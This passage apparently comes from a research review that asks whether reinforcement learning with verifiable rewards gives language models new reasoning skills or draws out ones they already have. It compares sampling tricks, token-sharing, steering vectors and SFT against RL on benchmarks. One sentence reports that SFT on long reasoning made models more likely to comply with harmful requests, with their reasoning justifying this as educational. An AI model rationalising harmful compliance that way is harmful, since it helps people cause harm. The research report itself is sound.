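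Cheng and colleagues conclude that RLVR brings out what a model already knows in mathematics and teaches it new skills in logic. Their results are consistent with this, but they don't measure what the pretraining data contained. Training on mathematics, programming or science may improve performance on the other two because they share methods, such as setting up equations and calculating step by step, while logic puzzles require different ones. A puzzle with many linked deductions also gives a model many chances to make a mistake, so a model that has only become more reliable could again appear to have learned new skills. One could separate these explanations by repeating the study with a model such as Olmo, whose training text is public, and counting how often each kind of problem appears in that text.

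## How small a change turns a base model into a reasoning model

Counting attempts shows how often a base model succeeds, but not what it lacks when it fails. Other researchers intervene on the base model directly. They change something small about how it writes, usually without training it, and measure how much of RLVR's gain the change recovers:

recovery = (score with the change − base score) / (score after RLVR − base score)

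The argument is that if a small change to the base model recovers most of the gain from RLVR, the model probably already had the methods and RLVR only made it use them.

A small change can show that the base model already had the ability to reason only if the change doesn't itself supply that ability. A student who fails a test alone but passes when a teacher corrects one word in twenty-five may not have known the material. It therefore matters whether the help comes from the base model or from a model already trained with RLVR, and whether the score rises because of better reasoning or only because of better formatting.

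### Sharpening the base model's own preferences

Power sampling takes all its help from the base model. A language model gives every complete text a probability p, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raise this probability to a power α and sample from the result:

probability of choosing a text ∝ p(text)^α

They found that α = 4 worked best. At that setting, a solution that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. If RLVR only sharpens the base model's existing distribution, this kind of sampling should give similar results without further training.

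Lowering the sampling temperature also sharpens preferences, but it does so one token at a time, without accounting for what follows. Suppose a model starts 40% of its solutions with word A, always followed by the same solution, and 60% with word B, followed by one of three equally common solutions. Low-temperature sampling weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 0.6⁴, so it picks B 84% of the time. Power sampling weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 3 × 0.2⁴, so it picks A 84% of the time. It favours a first step that leads to one probable solution over one that leads to several less probable solutions.

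Computing the exact result is infeasible because it requires adding up the probabilities of all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximate it. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, then rewrites everything after a random point in the text so far. The algorithm scores both versions by their sharpened probabilities, correcting for how likely the rewriting was to produce each. It always accepts the new version if it scores higher and sometimes accepts it if it scores lower. After ten rewrites, the model moves on to the next block. The procedure doesn't check the answer, and it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

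The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B as percentages of problems solved with a single answer. GPQA is a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

| | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| After GRPO on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

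On MATH500, lowering the temperature recovers 67% of the gain from GRPO, and power sampling raises this to 87%. So ordinary sampling makes the base model look much worse than it is, and lowering the temperature corrects most of that. Power sampling's better score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, is less meaningful than it seems because the GRPO model had trained only on mathematics. With Phi-3.5-mini, power sampling scored 73.2% on HumanEval and GRPO scored 13.4%. But GRPO had lowered that model's score from 21.3% and hardly changed its mathematics score, so the gap mostly reflects a poor training run.

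In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) retested power sampling on three newer base models, two from the Qwen3 family and one from Llama. On MATH-500, power sampling beat ordinary sampling by 2.4 to 3.5 points, or 18% to 27% of the gain from RLVR. The two studies' results are closer than they appear, because the later study's baseline used a temperature of 0.6 and so already included part of the improvement. Karan and Du's own gain over low-temperature sampling was only 3 to 8 points.

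Power sampling brought no consistent gain on the harder AIME problems. It raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AIME 2025 from 9.6% to 13.8%, but always choosing the most probable token raised it to 13.3%. On AIME 2024 the model did slightly worse than with ordinary sampling, and the 8-billion-parameter model did worse in both years. With power sampling, the share of the smaller model's responses that lacked a final answer also rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 7% to 13%. Repeated text is easy to predict, so power sampling, which favours probable text, may well produce more of it.

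The approximation may also have been too rough. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 8,192 tokens, in 16 blocks of 512, but kept the limit of ten rewrites per block. The AIME results therefore count against this way of sharpening but don't prove that the base model lacks the necessary methods. On MATH-500, the argument from small changes holds for the part of the gain that sampling recovers, because that part came from the base model alone.

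### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

The main experiment by Zhang and colleagues recovers far more, but with help from the trained model. They applied GRPO to Qwen3-4B-Base without any SFT, using about 17,000 mathematics problems with duplicates of AIME 2022 and 2023 problems removed. This raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32% on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

They then let the two models write solutions together. At each step, both models compute probabilities for the next token from the text so far. If the same token is most probable under both models, the base model samples the next token as usual. Otherwise, the trained model supplies its most probable token.

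The models disagreed at about 4% of positions, so the base model wrote the rest of the text, but pass@1 still rose to 18.44%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain. On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered 87% to 107% of the gain with the three pairs of models. The base model's responses nearly doubled in length, to about 6,200 tokens, so the borrowed tokens also changed what it wrote afterwards.

This shows where in the text the gain lies, but not that the base model could make those choices itself. Four per cent of 6,200 tokens is about 250 tokens, and the trained model can use all the preceding text and whatever it learned from RLVR to choose each one. An AIME answer takes only 10 bits to specify, so if each of these tokens conveyed just one bit, together they would carry 25 times as much information as the answer. There is no sign that the trained model simply inserted the answers. Among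 9,099 replacements in successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed, only 2% were numbers and 75% were ordinary changes of wording, although a few words can also determine which approach a solution takes.

The experimenters separated the effects of several parts of this help:

| Change to the base model | AIME pass@1 | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00% | – |
| Starts with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
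| Starts with "Alright", then uses its own most probable token wherever the models disagree | 14.74% | 51% |
| Uses the trained model's token wherever they disagree | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Writes "Wait" according to a fixed rule | 4.48% | Worse than no change |

The trained model usually starts with "Alright", and so did every text the two models wrote together. Forcing the base model to start with this word, with no further help, recovered about a third of the gain. That estimate is rough, because the base model's score varied by about 2 points between runs and extending the opening to "Alright, I" lowered the result to 11.61%.

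The later replacements contributed more, adding another 5.2 points with the same opening (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.6). The trained model's particular choices mattered, since the third row of the table shows that most of this gain didn't come from making the base model less random at the difficult positions.

The attempts with "Wait" give some idea of what those choices involve. The trained model writes the word about 5.7 times per response, often before checking a result, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. Zhang and colleagues therefore made the base model write it whenever a section heading followed a formula, a rule they derived from places where the models disagreed. Accuracy fell by more than half. Forcing "Wait" into responses that began with "Alright" lowered it to 0.26%. Pausing to check helps at the right moment but disrupts a solution that was going well. These results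 fit Byrnes's view that RLVR teaches a model when to use a method. However, the fixed rules were crude, and a better one might have worked.

With 256 attempts per problem, the two models solved 67.5% of the problems when they produced solutions together, compared with 61.6% for the base model alone and 61.4% for the trained model alone. Only the lead over the trained model was statistically significant. The trained model's choices can thus help on problems that it doesn't solve alone, a benefit that its own pass@k doesn't measure. It remains unclear whether those choices reflect new methods or a better use of old ones.

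### Two opening tokens

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, looked for effective openings without using a trained model. They took the 20 two-token openings to which a base model assigned the highest probability on 30 mathematics problems. The model wrote 16 solutions to every problem with each opening. The researchers then kept the opening whose answers agreed most with one another, which didn't require knowing the correct answers.

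For Olmo-3-7B, the best opening was a full stop with a blank line, followed by "Okay". It raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% for a version trained with RLVR. For Qwen3-14B, "Alright" and a comma raised accuracy from 72% to 87%. Longer solutions don't fully explain the improvement. When the researchers cut off Olmo's responses at the same length, the opening still helped at limits of 1,000 tokens or more, and some other openings produced much longer responses with worse results.

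This is good evidence that Olmo could already solve many of these problems. Two tokens that are the same for every problem can't contain its solution. They made the model write in a way it had already learned but didn't use often enough. RLVR did much the same, raising the probability of the opening from 14% to 65% in Olmo and from 4% to 58% in Qwen. The parity experiment had a similar result, with a model that had learned a reliable long method but used it in only a quarter of its attempts.

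Wang and colleagues attribute much more of RLVR's gain to the opening than the AIME results suggest. When their Olmo base model continued from an opening written by its RLVR-trained version, it reached about the same accuracy as that version. The studies used different models and training problems, which may explain the difference. Another possible reason is that Wang and colleagues allowed almost 32,000 tokens per response, nearly four times the limit in the AIME experiment, which gave a base model more room to work through a hard problem once it had started well.

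"Okay" works because of the training text. The word opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training data. To test the connection, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a mid-training mixture of 10 billion tokens and trained the model again. Before the replacement, responses that began with "Chicken" were correct 2.4% of the time. Afterwards, they were correct 37.2% of the time, almost as often as responses that began with "Okay", at 38.3%. "Okay" still worked even though it no longer occurred in the mid-training text, probably because it had already helped before that stage.

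The experiment changed the word that brings out the reasoning but left the reasoning traces in place, so it doesn't test whether the model learned its methods from those traces. If it did, reinforcement still contributed indirectly to the result, through the traces that o4-mini wrote. In that case, the opening shows that the methods were present before Olmo's RLVR stage, but not that they came from ordinary human text. None of the openings tested worked for Llama-3.1-8B, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the models' training data may explain the difference.

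### Steering the model's internal activity

A model's text shows only part of its computation. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations, the numbers it computes to produce each token, to try to separate the methods it has from its ability to tell when to use them.

To list the methods, the researchers had each trained model solve problems and averaged its activations over each sentence. They then sorted the sentences into categories with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each average with a few components from a fixed list. They limited the list to between 5 and 15 components for each model so that each component would stand for a common kind of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. Another language model read sentences from each category and named it.

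Next, they looked for a way to produce each kind of step in the base model. They gave it the trained model's solutions and noted where the two models predicted different next tokens. For each kind of step, they adjusted a steering vector to make the base model more likely to predict the trained model's token. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to the model's activations, in this case about a third of the way through the network. They trained a small network to set how strongly to apply the vector.

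In the hybrid model, the base model generates every token. Whenever the trained model would generate a different one, the autoencoder uses the trained model's activations to classify the reasoning step. The vector for that category then steers the base model towards such a step.

Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of base and trained models. For the four models trained with RLVR alone, the hybrids recovered 76% of the gain on average over three sets of mathematics problems. For models trained wholly or partly on demonstrations, the average was 11%. The difference is easiest to compare for three models that started from Qwen2.5-32B and reached similar scores on MATH500:

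| Training after the base model | Base | Hybrid | Trained model | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Distillation from R1 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| SFT followed by RLVR (QwQ) | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

The researchers conclude that RLVR mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation gives it new or changed ones. This is plausible, since only distillation trains a model to copy a teacher, which may work differently. Larger distilled models had higher recovery than smaller ones, perhaps because a larger base model already has more of the teacher's mechanisms.

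Control experiments support the idea that both the kind of step and its timing matter. With two of the RLVR models, the full method recovered about 77% of the gain. Choosing the category at random lowered this to 20–28%. Random steering vectors made the model perform worse than the base model. Steering at random positions recovered 28% with the larger model and nothing with the smaller.

The average of 76% slightly overstates how well the hybrids did, though. On the two harder sets of problems, the hybrids built from the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models recovered only about half of the gain. The smallest model raised the average, but RLVR had improved that model by just 9 or 10 points on those sets, so there was little to recover. The unrecovered half could come from new methods, or from finer judgements about timing than a dozen categories can capture.

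Like the shared solutions on AIME, the hybrid depends on the trained model throughout. The trained model gives narrower help here, because it picks a kind of step and a strength instead of a word. Sixty choices among ten categories could in theory convey about 200 bits, but the vectors are the same for every problem, and it is hard to see how "check this result" could convey the answer. Another possible explanation for the low recovery in distilled models, which Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, is that a single vector is too simple to reproduce a mechanism the base model has.

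If their reading is right, it supports the view that models learn methods through imitation, but the imitation here includes distillation from R1, which had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. QwQ's hybrid resembled those of the distilled models, although QwQ's training had ended with RLVR. The results for RLVR alone may therefore not apply to today's reasoning models, most of which go through SFT first.

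### When the small change is mostly formatting

Du and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from a model before RLVR and from 12 later checkpoints, so that each component meant the same thing throughout. Only about ten components changed much. Those that grew stronger responded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas, while some that responded to the objects and units in a problem grew weaker.

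The researchers report that strengthening the first group in the original model recovers around 80% of RLVR's gain. However, the gain is mostly in formatting, because the model could already solve many of the problems but had to learn to mark its answers properly. It was also an instruction-tuned version of Qwen, not a base model. The share of answers that were correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2% with steering and to 17.5% with RLVR. Accuracy regardless of format rose from 27.5% to 33.3% with steering and to 30.8% with RLVR, which are small changes for a test of this size.

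Real improvements in reasoning were harder to transfer. Du and colleagues identified another group of components that the model needed for arithmetic. Removing them after RLVR lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%. But when the researchers strengthened them in the original model, accuracy rose by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from RLVR in that test. The trained model kept these components active throughout a solution, while in the original model their activity faded. RLVR had apparently improved the model's ability to sustain a computation, which strengthening the components by a fixed amount didn't reproduce.

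Longer training also improved more than formatting. Du and colleagues' small Qwen model gained 11 points in its extended run, which they regard as a modest improvement in reasoning. In the same run, the share of answers in the required format rose from 11% to 98%, so a study that gave credit only to properly formatted answers would have exaggerated the improvement several times over.

Adding a few worked examples to the prompt is a much simpler change, and its effect depends on how hard the problems are. In another test by Du and colleagues, it raised accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% reached with RLVR. On the harder MATH-500, it raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% for RLVR.

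### Random rewards and random weights

If RLVR mainly brings out what a model already has, the reward may not need to be accurate. *Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao and others, tested this with rewards unrelated to whether the answer was right. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the result, even random rewards can improve some models by making them use habits from pretraining more often. When the reward is a coin toss, correct and incorrect attempts have the same advantage on average, so the model can't learn from the reward which methods work. Any improvement must come from what the model already knew and from side effects of the training algorithm.

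The model may already have known a method for solving the test problems, or it may have known the answers. Critics have raised the possibility of contamination, where the problems and their solutions were in the pretraining text. If so, training that makes the model favour its most familiar responses would help it recall solutions, and accuracy would rise without any better reasoning. Testing the model on problems written after pretraining would help to separate the two explanations. Until such tests rule out recall, gains from random rewards on well-known test sets are weak evidence that the model already knew a method. They are better evidence that a higher score after RLVR doesn't prove that the model learned from correct rewards.

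In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) replaced training with random changes to a model's weights. They created up to 5,000 copies of the model, added a little random noise to all the weights in each, and tested every copy on a small set of problems. The best 50 copies then voted on the answer to each new problem. This mostly matched or beat GRPO with the same amount of training compute. They conclude that a large pretrained model has many close variants that specialise in particular tasks, so random guessing is enough to find them.

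But in some of their comparisons 50 votes compete with a single attempt by the GRPO model, and they attribute part of the gain to better formatting. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, confirmed that the method works and then showed that it doesn't need altered weights. They left the model unchanged and gave each voter a fixed random preference for some tokens over others. They also tried a plain majority vote over 50 ordinary samples. These are their results for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct:

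| | Countdown | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from the unchanged model | 66.6% | 63.3% |
| Vote with random changes to the weights | 91.7% | 80.7% |
| Vote with random token preferences | 90.7% | 81.3% |
| Vote over ordinary samples | 92.1% | 77.7% |

For this model, voting explains most of the gain. With weaker models, it also mattered that the researchers had selected the best voters. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct had already been trained well beyond the base stage, so its results are weak evidence of what pretraining alone supplies. Voting also works only when the model finds the correct answer often enough. A correct answer that appears in 30% of attempts can win the vote if the wrong answers are all different, but one that appears once in a thousand attempts will almost always lose.

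## Whether outcome rewards generalise better than demonstrations

Most of the experiments so far tested models on the kinds of problem they had trained on. Supporters of reinforcement also argue that what a model learns from rewards carries over better to unfamiliar problems. They reason that a model rewarded only for correct results has to learn what makes a result correct, while a model that copies demonstrations can do well in training by memorising them. The slogan for this claim, "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", comes from the title of an influential paper.

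### Changing the rules after training

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model under one set of rules and tested it under another. In their card game, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards into an expression equal to 24, using each card once. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where every hand contained at least one of them. The prompt always stated the current rule.

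The other task was to follow written directions through city streets. The model gave its moves as compass directions in training and as "left", "right", "slightly left" or "slightly right" in the test. Both tasks had a text version and an image version. For the image versions, the researchers also tested the model with the same rules but different visuals. They trained it on black cards and tested it on red ones, or trained it on routes in New York and tested it on 18 routes in nine cities.

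The model was Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which handles text and images. After some initial supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one copy continued with SFT and another switched to reinforcement learning, each with the same amount of compute. In reinforcement learning, the model could retry after a wrong answer, and a checking program returned feedback on what had gone wrong.

| Change in the test | After initial SFT | After more SFT | After reinforcement |
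|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Commands, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Commands, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour, images | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City, images | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Reinforcement raised every score, while further SFT lowered them all. But in the text version of the card game, reinforcement gained only 3.5 points, and about 70% of the final gap between the two methods came from the damage that SFT did to an ability the model already had. This damage also explains most of the gap on new commands in the text version of the street task, where the model chose 81% of its moves correctly before the extra SFT and almost none afterwards. The results for new cities are better evidence that reinforcement taught something, since the percentages correspond to 3 of the 18 routes before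 reinforcement and 14 after.

The figures for new commands measure accuracy per move. On a ten-move route, a model with 80.8% accuracy would reach the destination 12% of the time, and one with 91.8% accuracy would reach it 43% of the time. With images, neither method completed more than 1% of routes under the new commands.

Chu and colleagues show the scores under the training rules only as curves. In the card game with images, SFT never scored much above 30% even under those rules, although the researchers tried ten more runs with other settings. Its poor result in that game therefore reflects a failure to learn the task in the first place.

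The success of reinforcement also depended on the amount of SFT before it and the number of checks per problem. Without the initial SFT, every run failed because the model rambled and the program couldn't find an answer to score. After too much SFT, reinforcement couldn't restore the model's ability to follow new commands. With one check per problem, reinforcement improved the score under new card values by only 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points with ten checks. Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on examples that included mistakes and the program's comments, but the model still got worse under the new rule.

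### Models that ignored the instructions

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, investigated why SFT fails when the rules change. They repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on demonstrations from search programs. In Sokoban, each demonstration gave only the next move, as "up", "down", "left" or "right". In the test, the prompt replaced these words with numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols.

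Qwen solved 98% of the puzzles with the original commands and none with any of the new ones. To find out why, the researchers ran a version of the test in which the prompt announced new commands but the program still accepted only the old ones. Qwen solved 93% of these puzzles and Llama 90%. The models could still solve the puzzles but did not use the part of the prompt that named the commands. That part had been the same in every training example, so they could reduce the loss without learning to use it.

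The remedy was to vary it. Lin and colleagues gave the four directions different random names in each Sokoban example, and used several sets of card values in the card game. They also tried demonstrations that included a chain of thought. These are Qwen's results, as percentages solved:

| Training | Sokoban, original commands | Sokoban, numbers as commands | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, training values | Cards, values 11, 12 and 13 | Five cards |
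|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 6 | 0 |
| The same with varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 9 | 78 | 7 | 1 |
| SFT on chains of thought | 100 | 80 | 28 | 95 | 86 | 26 |
| The same with varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 40 | 96 | 89 | 29 |
| Brief SFT, then GRPO | 90 | 69 | 10 | 93 | 80 | 22 |

Varied prompts solved the problem of new commands in Sokoban. The table only partly supports what Lin and colleagues think, which is that varied prompts also resolve the failures that Chu and colleagues reported. Varied prompts raised the score from 23% to 71% when the jack, queen and king all counted as 5, but only from 6% to 7% under Chu's own card rule. Chu's rule is harder because it requires calculations with 11, 12 and 13, numbers that never appeared in the standard training games. The original test therefore combined a new instruction with harder arithmetic, and SFT needed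 written-out reasoning to cope with the arithmetic.

The comparison with reinforcement is less conclusive. In Sokoban, the program gave the full reward only for the move in its own solution and almost none for an equally good move, which is closer to imitation than to rewarding the model for solving the puzzle. Llama also trained poorly on this reward, reaching only 43% with the original commands. With five cards, Llama did better after reinforcement (37%) than after the best SFT (23%). The researchers chose the best checkpoint for each method by its average on these same tests, which may inflate all the results.

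Lin and colleagues got the chains of thought by training Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on each task and keeping only its correct solutions. So the best SFT results show that a model can generalise well after imitating another model that learned from rewards.

### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) studied training on mathematics, which is closer to how developers train reasoning models than card games and box puzzles are. According to Lin and colleagues' summary, models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning also improved on other reasoning tasks and on tasks that need little reasoning, whereas models trained on mathematics with SFT often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

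Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that this SFT had been too short. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions by Qwen3-32B, keeping only those with correct answers. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics, little better at some programming and science tests, and worse at following instructions, much as Huan and colleagues had found. When training continued for eight passes, many of the scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's.

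Early in training, the model wrote very long solutions and kept returning to approaches that led nowhere. Later its solutions became shorter and more accurate, which suggests that it copied the look of long reasoning before it learned to use it. Performance dropped broadly again only under a much more aggressive schedule, with a doubled, constant learning rate and sixteen passes.

Ren and colleagues also varied the training data. LiveCodeBench tests programming and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. The first row is the base model, and the others are the results after SFT:

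| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same without the reasoning | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath, a public set of solutions | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown with long reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Training on long solutions to Countdown, a number puzzle, improved performance on science and programming, although the puzzle involves neither. The model had probably learned habits such as checking and backtracking, which Gandhi and colleagues found to matter in their experiments with the same puzzle. Training on poor NuminaMath solutions, by contrast, lowered every score in the table, including the one for mathematics.

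The benefits depended on the base model. Training on Countdown solutions raised Qwen3-14B's MATH500 score by 13.7 points but InternLM2.5-20B's by only 0.8. InternLM is the larger model but started from a much lower score. Ren and colleagues report that weaker models gained little from long solutions or got worse at mathematics, and that they tended to write at length without reasoning better. SFT on long reasoning also made even strong models more likely to comply with harmful requests. In their reasoning, the models justified complying, for example by deciding that a request was for educational purposes.

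These results show that SFT on mathematics can help in other domains. But the comparison is with the base model, so the results don't show that SFT works as well as reinforcement learning.

### Staying close to the starting model

The usual explanation for reinforcement's advantage is that it changes a model less. Researchers measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the new and old models give to each response:

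KL = Σ new(response) × log(new(response) / old(response))

The divergence is zero if every response has the same probability under both models. It is large if the new model often writes responses that the old one would almost never write.

Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal (2025) developed this explanation in *RL's Razor*. According to Lin and colleagues, the three researchers found that SFT causes more forgetting than reinforcement and shifts the model's output distribution further. They attribute the smaller shift under reinforcement to training on on-policy data, which consists of the model's own attempts. Huan and colleagues likewise found that models stayed closer to their base after reinforcement than after SFT.

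A small calculation shows why on-policy data has this effect. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts. Method A accounts for 30% of all attempts, method B for 9.9% and method C for 0.1%. If training removes the failures and keeps the proportions among the correct methods, A rises to 75% and B to about 25%. The divergence from the original model is then −log 0.4, or 0.92, which is the lowest possible for a model that always succeeds. If the model instead copies a teacher who always uses method C, it is also right every time, but the divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9. Reinforcement can move the model further than the minimum, for example by making it use only method A, but the divergence is then still only 1.2.

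This calculation covers only the training problems, not the other abilities a model may forget. Experiments have found that a larger shift on the training task goes with more forgetting elsewhere, but this doesn't follow from the formula.

Closeness to the starting model also explains only how a model keeps old abilities. A model that gets no further training has zero divergence and forgets nothing, but it also learns nothing. Ren and colleagues point out that many comparisons of SFT and reinforcement mainly measure what the model retains rather than what it gains. In Chu's tests with new commands, the large difference was mostly in retention. Showing that reinforcement teaches more general methods requires evidence of gains, like those in the new cities.

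Lin and colleagues tested the explanation by adding a penalty to SFT for moving away from the base model. This worked better than ordinary SFT when the instructions changed, so distance from the base model does seem to matter. But on these tasks the penalty helped less than training on varied prompts, which taught the model to read the instructions. It could also slightly lower performance on the training task and on harder versions of it.

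Reinforcement may also generalise better because of the problems it learns from. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Hou et al., 2026) attributes part of the advantage in models that handle images to an automatic preference for problems of medium difficulty. Such a preference arises in GRPO because the sizes of the eight advantages in a group add up to 8.0 when half the attempts succeed, 5.3 when only one does, and zero when all succeed or all fail. SFT gives an easy problem and an impossible one the same weight. If this explanation is right, a developer could get some of the same benefit with SFT by choosing its problems more carefully.

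### Giving SFT as much data as reinforcement

Comparisons between the two methods often give reinforcement far more text to learn from. When researchers train both on the same number of problems, SFT typically gets one solution per problem, while GRPO gets eight or more attempts. Hou and colleagues measured how much of reinforcement's advantage comes from this difference.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 17,391 mathematics problems with GRPO, using eight rollouts per problem. For SFT, they used solutions to the same problems from either the GRPO-trained model or the stronger Qwen3-14B. They tested the resulting models on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics, including science questions, planning and flight booking.

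| Training | SFT examples | General-reasoning average |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| RLVR | – | 43.8 |
| SFT, one solution each from Qwen3-14B | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT, one solution each from the RLVR-trained model | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, 70% RLVR-trained model and 30% Qwen3-14B | About 15,000 | 40.1 |
| SFT, solutions from Qwen3-14B | 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT, solutions from the RLVR-trained model | 138,000 | 43.7 |
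| SFT, 90% RLVR-trained model and 10% Qwen3-14B | 138,000 | 44.4 |

When trained on one solution per problem, SFT did about as well as RLVR in mathematics but fell well short of it elsewhere. Increasing SFT's data to about 39,000 examples, to match the number of correct rollouts in RLVR, closed most of the gap. Adding about 98,000 wrong rollouts, to match the total number of rollouts, closed the rest.

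The 90/10 mixture's 0.6-point lead is too small to show that it did better, because each average has a standard error of about 0.4 from the choice of test questions alone. Hou and colleagues also trained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture drew equally from both sources and scored 42.6, while RLVR scored 42.5. SFT therefore matched RLVR on both models but didn't clearly beat it on either.

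Much of what looked like better generalisation in these averages may have been better formatting, as in some of the experiments that steered a model's internal activity. Four of the twelve benchmarks account for nearly 90% of RLVR's improvement. One of them, MMLU-Pro, has ten options per question, so guessing would score about 10%. The base model scored 9.2%, RLVR raised this to 45.7%, and SFT on one solution per problem from Qwen3-14B lowered it to 1.1%. A score so far below guessing suggests that the grader often failed to find an answer in the required format. Without MMLU-Pro and a variant of it, RLVR's lead over SFT on one solution per problem from the RLVR-trained model shrinks from five points to about one and a half (44.7 against 43.2).

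Wrong solutions can help even though SFT makes them more probable, just as it does correct ones. A long solution with a slip near the end still contains many useful steps. Hou and colleagues had two other models assess 10,000 wrong solutions from each dataset, and the steps were rated entirely or mostly sound in 91% and 82% of cases. When the researchers replaced about 10,000 of the wrong solutions with new correct ones, the average hardly changed (43.4 instead of 43.7).

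A larger dataset also means more training, which alone could explain the improvement. To check this, Hou and colleagues repeated smaller datasets until the amount of computing was about the same. Models trained on fewer different solutions did worse on general reasoning. This is consistent with Ren's experiments, in which eight passes through 2,500 examples worked better than one pass through 20,000 (59.9% against 46.8% on GPQA), because both studies found that a model benefits from seeing the same problem several times. Hou's results add that it learns more from several solutions to a problem than from one solution repeated.

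### Why rare solutions might matter

Hou and colleagues think additional solutions help because they include uncommon methods. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each solution, which produced a list of 138, from case analysis to the pigeonhole principle. A few methods were very common and many were rare. The data from the RLVR-trained model covered 101 of the 138 methods with one solution per problem and 132 with eight. As the dataset grew, the fine-tuned models also used rare methods more often on tests outside mathematics.

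To test whether the training data caused this, the researchers removed solutions that used rare methods and retrained the model. On MMLU-Pro, the number of responses using rare methods fell from 550 to 455, and the number of those that were correct fell from 108 to 40. So models pick up rare methods from a few examples, but it is less clear that this explains the higher averages. These are counts of responses on tests where formatting also affected the scores, and many of the 138 labels, such as "logarithms" or "polygons", name a subject more than a way of solving problems.

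The paper also gives a theoretical explanation, using a very small network that can solve each problem by any of K methods. SFT's updates are proportional to how often a method appears in the data, so the network learns common methods well and rare ones poorly. In the theorem, SFT generalises to a method that makes up at least 1/log K of the data, but is right at most half the time on problems that need a method making up 1/K or less. For 100 methods, these thresholds are 22% and 1%. Reinforcement generalises to all the methods because every correct answer earns the same reward.

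That conclusion depends on the starting point. Before training, the network in the theorem has no bias towards any method for reinforcement to amplify. Real base models already use some methods more often than others, and reinforcement can amplify this bias at the expense of the less common methods.

### The training objective and the source of the text

In Hou's experiments, the source of the training text mattered much more than the training objective. With 138,000 examples, SFT on the RLVR-trained model's solutions gave an average score 7.0 points higher than SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions. RLVR itself gave an average only 0.1 points higher than SFT on the RLVR-trained model's solutions. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the two differences were 2.4 and 0.4 points.

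The RLVR-trained model was the better source of solutions to learn from, even though it was the weaker model. A likely reason is that it started from the same base as the model that learned from it, so its solutions were closer to what the learner would have written. This fits the explanation based on KL divergence. It also means that a strong teacher's solutions can be good for mathematics and still harm other abilities. Whether they let a model solve more problems when given many attempts is a separate question.

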